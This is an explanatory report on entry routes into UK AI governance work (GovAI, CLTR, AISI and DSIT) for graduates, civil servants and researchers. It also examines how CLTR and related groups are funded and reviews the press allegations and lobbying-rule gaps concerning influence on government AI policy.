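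In 2026 GovAI added an applied track to its summer fellowship for people who want to work in AI governance without doing research. According to *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track*, GovAI believed the field was short of operations and communications staff, managers and people who can deal with policymakers. CLTR's recent adverts suggest the same shortages. Partner organisations can propose projects, and GovAI lists AISI among those that have. A fellow on an AISI project could show AISI their work before applying for a job there, which a research paper alone might not do.

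GovAI's one-year research posts are better preparation for government because GovAI supports secondments for its research scholars, including to DSIT. It had 15 scholars in 2025 and hoped for 18 to 20 in 2026. Some who left in 2025 joined AISI or CLTR, so government and think tanks were recruiting from the same very small group.

The AI Governance Taskforce is easier to combine with an ordinary job. Arcadia Impact, a British charity that trains people to work on AI safety, says it ran the programme remotely from June to August 2026, for eight hours a week over twelve weeks. Participants work in teams of four on a piece of policy research. Opportunity Desk (2026) describes a later round for career changers, with expert partners from organisations including AISI, GovAI and CLTR. The work is unpaid and 96 hours is a substantial commitment, but a civil servant or a teacher could manage it without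 resigning.

Serving officials have another option in Imperial College London's nine-month AI policy fellowship, which 20 senior civil servants took in 2025. Imperial Policy Forum's *From Theory to Practice* invited applications for 2026. Fellows stay in their departments and learn about AI there, so government benefits immediately.

### HIPE and Impactful Government Careers

HIPE, the network that Dannreuther co-founded while she was an official, dealt directly with the civil service and later became Impactful Government Careers. It ran workshops, did research and coached civil servants one to one, according to EA Forum's *Impactful Government Careers (organization)*. Under its new name, it also helped outsiders "find and secure high impact civil service jobs", according to its *Mailing list Sign Up*.

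This was a sensible service to offer. Civil service applications have their own conventions, such as answering questions with structured examples of past behaviour, and an able applicant can fail because they don't know them. Giving this advice costs far less than employing someone at a think tank and could help many more people.

It is unclear what became of the organisation. Its EA Forum entry dates from October 2023, and the latest post listed there by someone writing for it is from November 2022. Its funding, the number of people it coached and the number who got jobs are also unclear. A newcomer in 2026 would need to check that it still replies to emails before relying on its help.

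### What career advisers recommend

The non-profit 80,000 Hours is the main source of career advice in effective altruism. Its British guide, *Policy-oriented government jobs*, recommends the civil service for people who have a good chance of reaching an influential role, can work on a pressing problem, and have some "edge" over the typical official. This edge might be specialist knowledge, or more concern for how a policy will affect the distant future.

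To estimate an official's direct effect, the guide divides the government's annual budget of £802 billion by the number of officials at graduate-scheme level or above, which gives about £6 million each. It then guesses that a talented official could improve how well budgets are spent by 1–10%, which would be worth £60,000 to £600,000 a year. One Treasury official told 80,000 Hours that she had determined how £250 million was spent, because ministers were only looking at larger sums.

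This calculation is very rough. Much of the budget goes on pensions, benefits and debt interest, which a policy adviser can't redirect. It also counts the same pound more than once, towards the influence of the adviser, the adviser's manager and the director above them. The budget matters less in AI policy, since a badly drafted rule for frontier models could do harm on a scale unrelated to what DSIT spends. The better part of the argument is that ministers don't have time to settle details, so other people have to settle them.

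The guide also argues that working in the civil service is good preparation for a job at a think tank or non-profit, because officials learn to write briefings, absorb a new subject quickly and persuade other departments, and they meet people across government. It suggests think tanks or academia mainly to people who would rather spend most of their time on research.

The adverts support the guide's view that experience in government is useful elsewhere. A one-year AI policy contract advertised on Escape the City in November 2025 offered £95,000 to £160,000, with a preference for candidates who already had a network in a major party, AISI, DSIT or the Foreign Office. An official could build most of that network through ordinary work.

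But the guide is old. 80,000 Hours' *New career review* announced it in 2017, more than five years before DSIT and AISI existed, and the guide's salary figures and some of the departments it names are long out of date. The charity's job board page, *UK Government*, still linked to the guide in June 2026, listed ten open British government roles and gave much the same reasons for taking them. Christians for Impact's *Should you be a Christian Civil Servant?* reuses much of the same research, so its agreement adds little independent support.

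### What participants report

GovAI reports that about 60% of its alumni had a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. The rest were mostly in graduate study, temporary jobs or other fields, including technical AI safety. The 60% includes jobs at companies and think tanks as well as in government.

It is much harder to say how many fellows would have found such work anyway. If half of the people GovAI nearly admitted had similar jobs a year later, the fellowship would have made the difference for about one fellow in ten. If only a fifth of them did, it would be closer to four in ten. GovAI's new database of its alumni's careers can't show which is closer to the truth.

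Participants' satisfaction is even weaker evidence. Sixteen people completed GovAI's part-time online policy course in 2025, and 90% of those who answered its survey said they would strongly recommend it. They had chosen the course, been selected for it and stayed for twelve weeks, and anyone who found it a waste of time had probably already left. The enthusiastic comments from officials that Imperial quotes about its fellowship are selective too, since a university is unlikely to publicise unfavourable ones.

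The best comparison in government is with the Fast Stream, the civil service's graduate scheme, which takes about 1,000 people a year. Mason reports in the Guardian on an Institute for Government survey of more than 230 current and former participants. About four in ten had left early for better jobs elsewhere in the civil service, and more than 60% were unhappy with pay and benefits. Unhappy people may have been more likely to reply, but this survey at least includes people who left.

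Those departures are less serious than they look, because a graduate who leaves the scheme for a better civil service job has still got into government, and faster than planned. They are a bigger problem for the people who run the scheme than for someone deciding whether to apply.

The 80,000 Hours guide draws on interviews with eight civil servants, several of whom called the culture conformist, hierarchical and bureaucratic. Eight interviews are too few to show how common this view is, but the complaints are useful because they came from people who had stayed. There is no comparable survey of CLTR's staff, and CLTR has so few staff that it would be difficult to keep one anonymous.

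### A new graduate

A history graduate who has read a good deal about AI and has the right to work in Britain would almost certainly need a fellowship to start at a think tank, because CLTR has no obvious policy job for them. Applying to GovAI is worth a weekend, but the odds are about one in 200, so they can't rely on it. The Arcadia taskforce is easier to get into and would give them a piece of research to show an employer.

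DSIT's policy adviser post is a more realistic first job. A graduate would draft briefings, help with consultations and learn how officials' proposals reach ministers. The 80,000 Hours guide estimates that it takes about four years to get from a graduate scheme to grade 7, a middle-management level. By then the graduate would have some of the Whitehall experience that AISI required of its strategy lead and that CLTR would ideally like in a policy manager.

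The main drawback is that advisers don't choose their subject. DSIT would assign the 2026 advisers either to assurance (ways to check that AI systems deserve trust) or to consultations on matters such as deepfakes and copyright. Someone who cares only about engineered pandemics or losing control of AI may find this frustrating, but the skills carry over, and moving to another team is much easier from inside because departments advertise many jobs only to existing civil servants.

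Working in government first is the better choice for most graduates, except those who need a visa and the few whose research is already good enough to win a fellowship.

### A civil servant with five years' service

An official with five years in, say, the Department for Transport has experience of government that CLTR finds hard to teach, but lacks knowledge of AI. CLTR might pay them £65,000 to £75,000, which would be attractive if they earn around £55,000 in government, even after the loss of the civil service pension. They could also spend most of the week on one subject, publish under their own name and argue for policies that ministers dislike.

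They would also lose routine access to drafts and the ability to apply for internal vacancies. Their knowledge of who makes which decisions would be out of date after a reshuffle or two, and so less useful to CLTR.

The other choice is to move to DSIT or AISI. An existing civil servant could take the strategy lead job on loan, keeping their pension and the option to return at an agreed grade. They would learn the subject from AISI's researchers. Imperial's fellowship or the Arcadia taskforce could fill some of the gaps in the meantime.

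Moving within government looks better at this stage, unless the official has a specific proposal that no department will work on. A think tank is a good place to work on such a proposal, and the official could return to government afterwards through open competition. The think tank would benefit greatly from hiring this person, which may bias the career advice its staff give.

### A technical researcher

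Someone with a doctorate in machine learning and a few years of experience can earn more at AISI than at CLTR, the reverse of the usual pay gap. AISI has offered research scientists total packages of £105,000 to £145,000, according to IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*. At the top level, the base salary is £68,770, and a special allowance for technical talent makes up more than half of the package. CLTR's policy managers earn well under £100,000.

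AISI also has the models, computing power and colleagues doing similar work, so a researcher who wants to keep doing experiments has little reason to go through a think tank first. The government's Open-Source AI Fellowship is another direct route. Horton reports that fellows join DSIT's Incubator for AI, which built Humphrey, a set of tools that takes notes and summarises consultation responses for officials. The fellowship would teach a researcher how departments work, but very little about regulating frontier models.

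The choice is closer for a researcher who wants to move into policy. In January 2026 CLTR was particularly interested in people who knew both machine learning and biology, to assess the risks from AI tools and propose rules for them. A specialist could have real influence in such a small team. AISI's strategy and delivery jobs are an alternative, though they pay less than half as much as its research jobs and involve a lot of practical work such as contracts and ethical approvals.

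A short contract with CLTR or a GovAI fellowship would be a sensible test before giving up a research career. Technical skills go out of date quickly, so a researcher who spends three years on policy may find it hard to get the old job back.

### Few posts, few donors and an awkward label

CLTR has so few policy jobs that even excellent candidates will mostly fail to get one. Applying to GovAI, ControlAI and similar organisations as well helps, but they look for many of the same people. The argument that a few well-placed staff can matter a great deal may be a good reason for a donor to fund these jobs, but it doesn't make them easier to get. Applicants can improve their chances by applying to think tanks and government at the same time, which takes little more than a few evenings.

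Dependence on a few donors is a risk to employees as well as to the organisation. Besides its three-year grant to CLTR, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offered to match up to £3 million raised elsewhere. It also funds GovAI, so someone who moves between the two still relies partly on the same funder. Three years of secure funding is more than many charities can offer, and the matching gives CLTR a reason to find other donors. The civil service makes cuts too, but its departments rarely close because one funder withdraws, and a new graduate with no savings has reason to consider this.

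The last worry is that links to effective altruism could count against someone in Whitehall. American journalists have treated such links as news in themselves. In November 2025, the Washington Examiner's *effective altruism* page carried a headline about a linked non-profit placing fellows in "key government offices". There is little evidence on whether British recruiters hold such links against candidates. The civil service must appoint on merit, which offers some protection, but an interviewer may still have private doubts about a candidate who seems to have an agenda.

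The effect probably depends on the team. The only essential requirement for AISI's strategy and delivery adviser was wanting to reduce the risks that frontier AI poses to people and society. Two years at CLTR would be good evidence of that, but a DSIT team working on copyright might take them as a sign that the applicant would soon be bored. An applicant can deal with this by explaining in plain language what they did and why it is useful to the team, and by showing that they could carry out a minister's decision they had argued against.

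## Who paid, what was disclosed and what journalists alleged

When CLTR staff are asked about effective altruism, the questions are partly about their donors. Most of the money on public record comes from Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Tallinn co-founded Skype and also helped to start the Cambridge centre. Open Philanthropy mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

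### CLTR's grants

Tallinn gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, an American body that runs grant rounds for him and a few other donors and publishes the results. CLTR first appears, under its legal name of Alpenglow, in the fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021). It appears again in *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) and in the next year's list (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2022). *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) list more recent grants.

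The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with extreme technological risks, disclosed its grant to CLTR in *Centre for Long-Term Resilience (Alpenglow Group Limited)* (2023). The EA Forum entry on CLTR lists two other donations, taken from the think tank's annual report for 2022.

| Date | Donor | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | EA Funds | $100,000 | For work on Britain's resilience to global catastrophes |
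| First half of 2021 | Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1,013,000 | General support |
| Second half of 2021 | Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $885,000 | General support |
| First half of 2022 | Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $908,000 | General support |
| Reported for 2022 | An unnamed private foundation | Over £1 million | Unknown |
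| Reported for 2022 | Powoki Foundation | $100,000 | Unknown |
| December 2023 | Future of Life Institute | $769,000 | General support |
| Second half of 2024 | Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1,083,000 | General support |
| 2025 | Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $565,000 | General support; $38,000 depends on other donors giving too |
| Undated | Open Philanthropy | £4 million over three years | General support, plus up to £3 million to match other donations |

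Tallinn's first three grants total $2,806,000, though these are recommendations, and the fund warns that a few may fall through. The money went through a charity, at first the Centre for Effective Altruism and later Founders Pledge, presumably for tax reasons. The Centre for Effective Altruism seems only to have passed the money on, and not to have been CLTR's parent body, even where it is named as the recipient.

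The list is probably incomplete. It leaves out individual donors, Founders Pledge's 2026 grant and the AI Security Institute's payment for the incident observatory, because the amounts aren't public. In its report on the 2021 grants, EA Funds told applicants that it could make anonymous grants, or refer them to private donors who didn't need to report anything. There is no sign that CLTR used either option, but an outsider couldn't tell if it had.

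The unnamed foundation is the largest gap in the disclosures. According to the EA Forum, CLTR described it as interested mainly in impact investing, social responsibility and grants that benefit poorer countries. That doesn't sound much like an EA fund, so the foundation may be CLTR's best evidence of support from outside the movement, but nobody can check this without knowing its name.

### How dependent CLTR is on two donors

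CLTR's filed accounts don't show its income or donors, because a company of its size doesn't have to publish either. According to Companies House data, CLTR had £3.84 million in the bank at the end of November 2024, over £1 million more than a year before, and had grown from eight employees to fifteen. Its liabilities almost equalled its assets, leaving net assets of £272. CLTR seems to count a grant as a liability until it has spent the money, so the low figure probably isn't a sign of financial trouble.

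The funding in the table totals about $11.8 million, counting the unnamed foundation's contribution as £1 million and matching funds as zero. Open Philanthropy supplied about 43% of that and Tallinn about 38%. Tallinn's share was about 56% up to the end of 2023, before his two latest grants, so CLTR went from relying mostly on one donor to relying mostly on two. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, though most of the institute's money came from elsewhere.

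In any one year, dependence on Open Philanthropy could be higher. Its grant is worth £1.33 million a year. If each employee costs £100,000 a year with overheads, which is a guess, the grant would pay for nearly 90% of the cost of 15 employees, or just over half the cost of 25.

The matching offer doesn't reduce this dependence very quickly, because every pound from someone else brings in another pound from Open Philanthropy:

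| Raised from other donors | Open Philanthropy gives | Total | Open Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 million | £5 million | £6 million | 83% |
| £3 million | £7 million | £10 million | 70% |
| £6 million | £7 million | £13 million | 54% |

CLTR's bank balance would cover about two and a half years of spending at £1.5 million a year, so it could probably risk displeasing a donor, which few small think tanks could do.

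CLTR shares donors with related organisations. In 2021 Tallinn's recommended grants to CLTR, GovAI, the Cambridge centre and the parliamentary group for future generations totalled about $2.8 million. An official who received similar advice from all four would have heard it from separate staffs with a shared donor.

### The parliamentary group and Wes Streeting's adviser

The British press took up the subject in April 2023, five months after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been one of effective altruism's biggest donors. *Effective Altruism Is Infiltrating UK Politics and It’s Time We Woke Up* (Tiratelli, 2023) appeared in the left-wing outlet Novara Media. Tiratelli, a sociologist at University College London, disclosed having long given away a tenth of income, as many effective altruists do.

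According to Tiratelli, the APPG for Future Generations had received £242,000 from prominent supporters of the movement, including Moskovitz and Tallinn, which made it one of the twenty richest groups of its kind. About half of that can be matched to a single grant of $171,000, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for the group in 2021. The total was still not much money in absolute terms, and the group struggled to pay two part-time directors and a junior.

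The other figure was £30,000 from a new organisation, Labour for the Long Term, to pay for a policy adviser to Wes Streeting, then shadow health secretary. Labour for the Long Term told Tiratelli that it did not "campaign for or align" itself with longtermism or effective altruism. It quoted an article by Keir Starmer about making the world safer for the next generation. It would not name its donors, saying only that they were all Labour supporters giving in a personal capacity.

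That reply doesn't rule out a connection, because a Labour supporter can also be an effective altruist. Tiratelli's evidence for a connection was the group's name, its unusual wealth for a Labour campaign, and its support for "street votes", a planning reform that is popular with effective altruists but also with many people outside the movement. Streeting did receive the gift, but its link to the movement is an inference, which a list of donors would have confirmed or refuted.

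### The revolving door

Tiratelli also reported that research centres close to effective altruism had built what an unnamed Cabinet Office source called a "revolving door" with the civil service. The article's two examples were Impactful Government Careers, whose head was an official on a career break paid for by the Centre for Effective Altruism, and CLTR, which two former civil servants had set up.

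The first example is stronger, since a movement body was paying a serving official to advise other officials about their careers. The CLTR example shows only that two people left government. Tiratelli put CLTR's funding at over £2 million a year, with a substantial proportion from Tallinn and the American podcaster Sam Harris. That is plausible for 2022, when the known grants in the table alone come to about £1.8 million. CLTR, with a handful of staff, would then have had an income not far below that of the much older Institute for Public Policy Research, which raised £2.7 million in 2021.

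Some of the article's other evidence is thin, such as a rumour that Boris Johnson had read a key EA text while prime minister. Novara later corrected two claims about Bankman-Fried, but none about British politics.

Tiratelli printed no reply from CLTR. CLTR calls itself an independent think tank, and Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute also call it independent on their grant pages. CLTR also says openly that some of effective altruism's ideas have influenced it. These statements are compatible if "independent" means that no donor, party or company controls its advice. General support fits this meaning, because the donors did not tie their money to a particular paper or conclusion. But a minister could not learn from the word "independent" where the money comes from.

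Tiratelli objected mainly on political grounds, arguing that the movement keeps choosing market-friendly policies, such as deregulating to get more homes built instead of building council housing. That is a fair argument to have about Labour for the Long Term, but it has little to do with whether the Cabinet Office should look five years ahead when it assesses a pandemic.

### The taskforce's advisers

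In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, published an investigation of the government's AI taskforce in Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*. It alleged that private interests and effective altruism might both be distorting the taskforce's work, and examined four people:

| Person | Documented link | What The Citizens inferred |
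|---|---|---|
| Matt Clifford | Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had invested in the company Clifford co-founded | Clifford might favour DeepMind |
| Yoshua Bengio | Google had given about $10 million since 2016 to Mila, the Montreal research institute Bengio directs | Bengio might be too close to Google |
| David Krueger | About $2.3 million from EA bodies, and mentoring for 80,000 Hours | Krueger had a deep affiliation with the movement |
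| Paul Christiano | Worked at OpenAI until 2021 and had advised Open Philanthropy | Christiano had conflicts of interest through both |

The first two are ordinary questions about business and research funding, unrelated to effective altruism. They concern Google, whose interests differed from those of a charity worried about extinction. Putting all four in one article made the taskforce look more like a single faction than it was.

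Byline Times reported that Krueger had "personally received" the $2.3 million. At least some money of this kind went to research. In 2021 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1 million for Krueger's research group, payable through a Cambridge University charity. Academics raise grants to pay students and buy computing time, so calling this personal income is misleading. A taskforce would still have reason to ask about the funder.

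The best question was about Christiano, who was working at OpenAI and sharing a house with Open Philanthropy's executive director when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Open Philanthropy disclosed this when it published the grant. In 2023 the same director was advising Christiano's research centre, which the taskforce had chosen as a partner. DSIT did not answer when The Citizens asked whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, whose models the taskforce would be testing.

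DSIT did not answer the question, which needed only a yes or no. The taskforce had promised in its first progress report that appointments would follow the department's normal conflicts policy, but when Byline Times asked what that meant in practice, DSIT didn't answer that either. Nobody has shown that any of the four gave biased advice. The investigation established that some relationships existed and that the department was unwilling to explain how it dealt with them. It made no allegation against CLTR.

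### The Tony Blair Institute in DSIT

Under Labour, the same department took staff from organisations with much more money. In *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*, Shone (2026) reported for openDemocracy that the Tony Blair Institute, the Ellison Institute of Technology and the AI company Faculty had all put people into DSIT. Larry Ellison, who founded the software company Oracle, is behind the Ellison Institute and is the Tony Blair Institute's main donor.

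Laura Gilbert led the government's AI programme as a senior civil servant. She left for a job outside government, then went straight back to DSIT on a four-month secondment to hand over her team, and now heads AI at the Tony Blair Institute. She told openDemocracy that the Ellison Institute had seconded her to ensure a smooth transition. The rules that stop former officials from lobbying their old colleagues are of little use when a former official works alongside them again, though the handover had an obvious practical purpose.

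Tom Westgarth, a policy adviser at the Tony Blair Institute, spent eleven months in DSIT from November 2024 at the institute's expense. Shone reported that Westgarth had claimed a key role in drafting the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's main plan for using AI to promote growth, but the wording openDemocracy quotes from Westgarth's profile is about "delivering" the plan. The plan came out in January 2025, about two months after Westgarth arrived, so Westgarth spent most of the secondment carrying out a published policy.

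During the 2024 election campaign, Faculty lent an employee to Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, for one day a week over two months. Labour valued the gift at £36,000, which openDemocracy calculated was about £600 an hour. Kyle became science secretary, and that October Faculty seconded someone to his department for four months. The company has since won its two largest public contracts, worth £6 million and £4.5 million, both from other departments. The timing alone doesn't show that the secondments helped.

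The government told openDemocracy that it made "no apologies" for bringing in expertise from universities and industry, and that the usual propriety rules applied to all secondees. The Tony Blair Institute pointed out that Westgarth had announced the secondment at the time. Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, thought the arrangement would leave Britain permanently paying rent to large technology companies.

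### The Horizon fellows in Washington

The closest American comparison is the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that trains people in technology policy, pays them, and places them in government offices and think tanks. Open Philanthropy gave it $2.9 million to start. Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's organisations, gave $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The 2023 sum is about seven times what CLTR gets from Open Philanthropy in a year.

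Horizon has placed nine fellows with Republican members of Congress and six with Democrats, and others in the White House and the departments of defence and commerce. The Washington Examiner reports that a 1970 American law allows non-profits to pay people who work in government in this way. Many fellows then get permanent jobs in the offices they joined.

The newspaper's evidence of influence varies in strength. According to Horizon's own profiles, two fellows worked on export controls for advanced chips, and one of them worked in favour of the controls, as many effective altruists do. The newspaper also noted that Senator Jim Banks proposed a bill on chip exports while hosting a fellow. It couldn't establish whether the fellow worked on the bill, because Banks's office didn't reply. Banks may well have wanted such a bill anyway, as many Republicans who worry about China did.

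Tim Stretton, of the Project on Government Oversight, called the arrangement a conflict of interest and said the AI industry was putting staff into Congress. His second claim doesn't fit the money the newspaper traced, which came mostly from philanthropy. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, doesn't select fellows for their beliefs, and lets the host office direct their work. Someone close to the programme told the Washington Examiner that some fellows were sceptical of both effective altruism and export controls.

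### Source, scale or disclosure

These cases differ most obviously in scale. Ellison's foundation has given or promised the Tony Blair Institute at least £257 million since 2021, according to the New Statesman, nearly thirty times the total of CLTR's grants in the table. The institute has more than 900 staff and had a turnover of $145.3 million in 2023. An organisation of that size can lend a department several people, brief every minister and have a paper ready on any subject. CLTR is too small to do all of this and has to choose.

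But the objection can't rest on scale alone. One secondee in the right team may matter more than fifty reports, and Faculty gave Kyle only slightly more than Labour for the Long Term gave Streeting.

The source of the money matters more. Ellison's company, Oracle, sells databases and computing to governments, so it could gain a great deal from a policy that opens up public data. Faculty sells directly to departments. Tallinn and Moskovitz don't obviously profit if Britain assesses chronic risks properly or checks orders for DNA. Their interests in AI are less simple, because Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, in which Moskovitz also took part.

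How much these organisations disclosed did not depend on their size or motives. Horizon publishes profiles of its fellows and roughly where they went. Westgarth announced the secondment, but DSIT did not volunteer what it involved. CLTR's main donors publish their grants, but CLTR has no public list of the experts it placed. Labour for the Long Term had the least money and disclosed the least about its funding sources.

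If the people in these cases had swapped donors, many of their critics would have changed sides, so disclosure is the fairest test for all of them. But disclosure isn't enough by itself. Ellison's funding of Blair's institute was public knowledge, and that didn't give other organisations a comparable place in the department.

### What the rules leave unrecorded

Several sets of rules apply to this kind of influence, and each covers only part of it:

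| Rules | What the public can see | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| MPs' register of interests | Larger gifts, including free staff, and who gave them | Who funds the organisation that gave them |
| Register of APPGs | Outside money and help with running the group | Who chose the subjects and drafted the papers |
| Departments' conflict policies | Usually nothing | What advisers and secondees declared, and what the department did about it |
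| Business appointment rules | Advice on the new jobs of former ministers and senior officials | Arrivals from outside, and most secondees who go back to their employer |
| Lobbying Act 2014 | Firms that clients pay to lobby ministers or permanent secretaries | Anyone who lobbies for their own employer, and contact with other officials |

The Lobbying Act has the widest gap, because a consultant who emails a minister for a paying client has to register, but CLTR, the Tony Blair Institute and Google can send their own staff to lobby without registering. Departments separately publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations. Those lists should include events like CLTR's 2024 roundtable with Michelle Donelan, but they wouldn't cover its comments on draft risk assessments, which probably had more effect.

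The business appointment rules define lobbying more broadly. ACOBA, the committee that then advised on such jobs, defined it in *Business Appointment Application* (2025) as any communication with government meant to influence a decision, policy, contract or grant. Most of CLTR's work would count, but the definition binds only former ministers and officials.

The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) wrote to Rishi Sunak about his job at Anthropic. Until July 2026, two years after he left office, he could not lobby the British government for the company, approach it first, or advise on bids for government work. Only the ban on using privileged information has no end date. Sunak had told ACOBA that the role was internal and that he would give the pay to charity.

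The Civil Service Commission now advises on the jobs that the most senior officials take after leaving government. Its *Advice Letter Michael Potter Advisory Board Member UKAI* (2026) concerns a former government digital chief who wanted to join the advisory board of an AI trade association more than a year after leaving. Departments decide most cases below that level themselves, and they can be lenient. DSIT's head of AI engineering left on 1 December 2025 and joined Anthropic's technical staff the next day, according to UK government transparency data.

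DSIT also set conditions for another official, who went to the Tony Blair Institute. According to the UK government's record, the official could not lobby, but could deal with government on matters "aligned with government policy" and contact the department to maintain day-to-day relationships. These exceptions cover much of what a policy think tank does. They also favour organisations that agree with ministers, because a former official who wants to help carry out a policy is freer to deal with government than one who thinks the policy is wrong.

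### The case for philanthropic money

The best argument for donors like Tallinn is that someone has to pay people to understand frontier models and explain them to officials, and the most likely alternative is the AI industry. AI companies have the most money and knowledge, but they also want to sell products and avoid rules. A company that builds frontier models seems very unlikely to pay for work like CLTR's report on emergency powers.

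Philanthropists also funded this work early. Tallinn's first million dollars came in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, when few voters or ministers were asking about advanced AI. A government could fund such work itself, and AISI has begun to, but it is awkward for a department to pay people whose job includes telling it that it is unprepared.

The investments in Anthropic weaken this argument but don't refute it. CLTR's proposals would have put duties on Anthropic along with everyone else, and nothing suggests that either investor asked for favours. Still, two large donors to a body that advises on AI regulation bought shares in a company that such regulation would cover. CLTR would do well to mention this next to its claim of independence, whatever the donors have since done with the shares.

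### The case against

The best argument on the other side is that donors can shape what ministers hear by deciding which organisations exist, even if nobody ever gave CLTR an order. If two donors think catastrophic risk is the most important subject, professional staff in London will work on it and have briefings ready whenever a committee opens an inquiry. People denied a benefit by a faulty algorithm may have a stronger claim on a minister's time but nobody to write a briefing for them.

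The Survival and Flourishing Fund is unusually open about how it makes this choice. It appoints about six recommenders, or twelve in recent rounds. Each estimates how much good another dollar would do at every applicant, with the value falling as the applicant gets more. Tallinn then specifies how much to trust each recommender. Software calculates grants from these judgements, everyone discusses and revises them, and Tallinn makes the final adjustments. The fund designed this process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone quite likes.

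That is a thoughtful way to spend money, and it probably funds odd ideas that a committee would reject, but the money still belongs to one person. The named recommenders have included Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the first executive director of the Cambridge centre. Others have chosen to stay anonymous. The fund doesn't publish individual scores, so outsiders can't see which recommenders favoured CLTR.

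In 2024 Tallinn added separate panels for fairness and for freedom. The main panel recommended $11.78 million, including $1,037,000 for CLTR. The fairness panel recommended $2.26 million, or 12% of the round, including $10,000 for CLTR. In 2025 the fairness panel recommended nothing for CLTR, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

The main panel recommended nothing for GovAI in 2025, while the fairness panel recommended $318,000, so not everyone who cares about fairness regards research on frontier AI as a distraction. But the fairness panel had far less money to recommend, and Tallinn decided how much.

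Open Philanthropy's grant falls under two of its priorities, advanced AI and pandemics, which are also the two dangers CLTR works on. CLTR had chosen these subjects before the grant, so the donor didn't impose them. Open Philanthropy made an organisation that already shared its priorities much bigger, which has a similar effect on what officials hear as imposing them would.

Defenders can reply that ministers are free to reject advice and often have, including most of the stronger proposals in *Future Proof*. Trade unions, companies and churches also pay people to put their case, and few of them publish as much about their money as Tallinn does. This is a good reply to the suggestion that donors control policy, but a weaker one to the complaint about who gets a hearing, because CLTR's donors answer to nobody in Britain, whereas union members can vote out their leaders.

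More donors would help, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund has begun to push for them by making some grants conditional on outside money. In 2025 this condition applied to $696,000 of GovAI's $756,000, but to only $38,000 of CLTR's $565,000. CLTR could publish each large donor's share of its income immediately, at almost no cost. Finding enough British donors to replace either of the two largest would take years, and some of them would have their own views about which risks matter.
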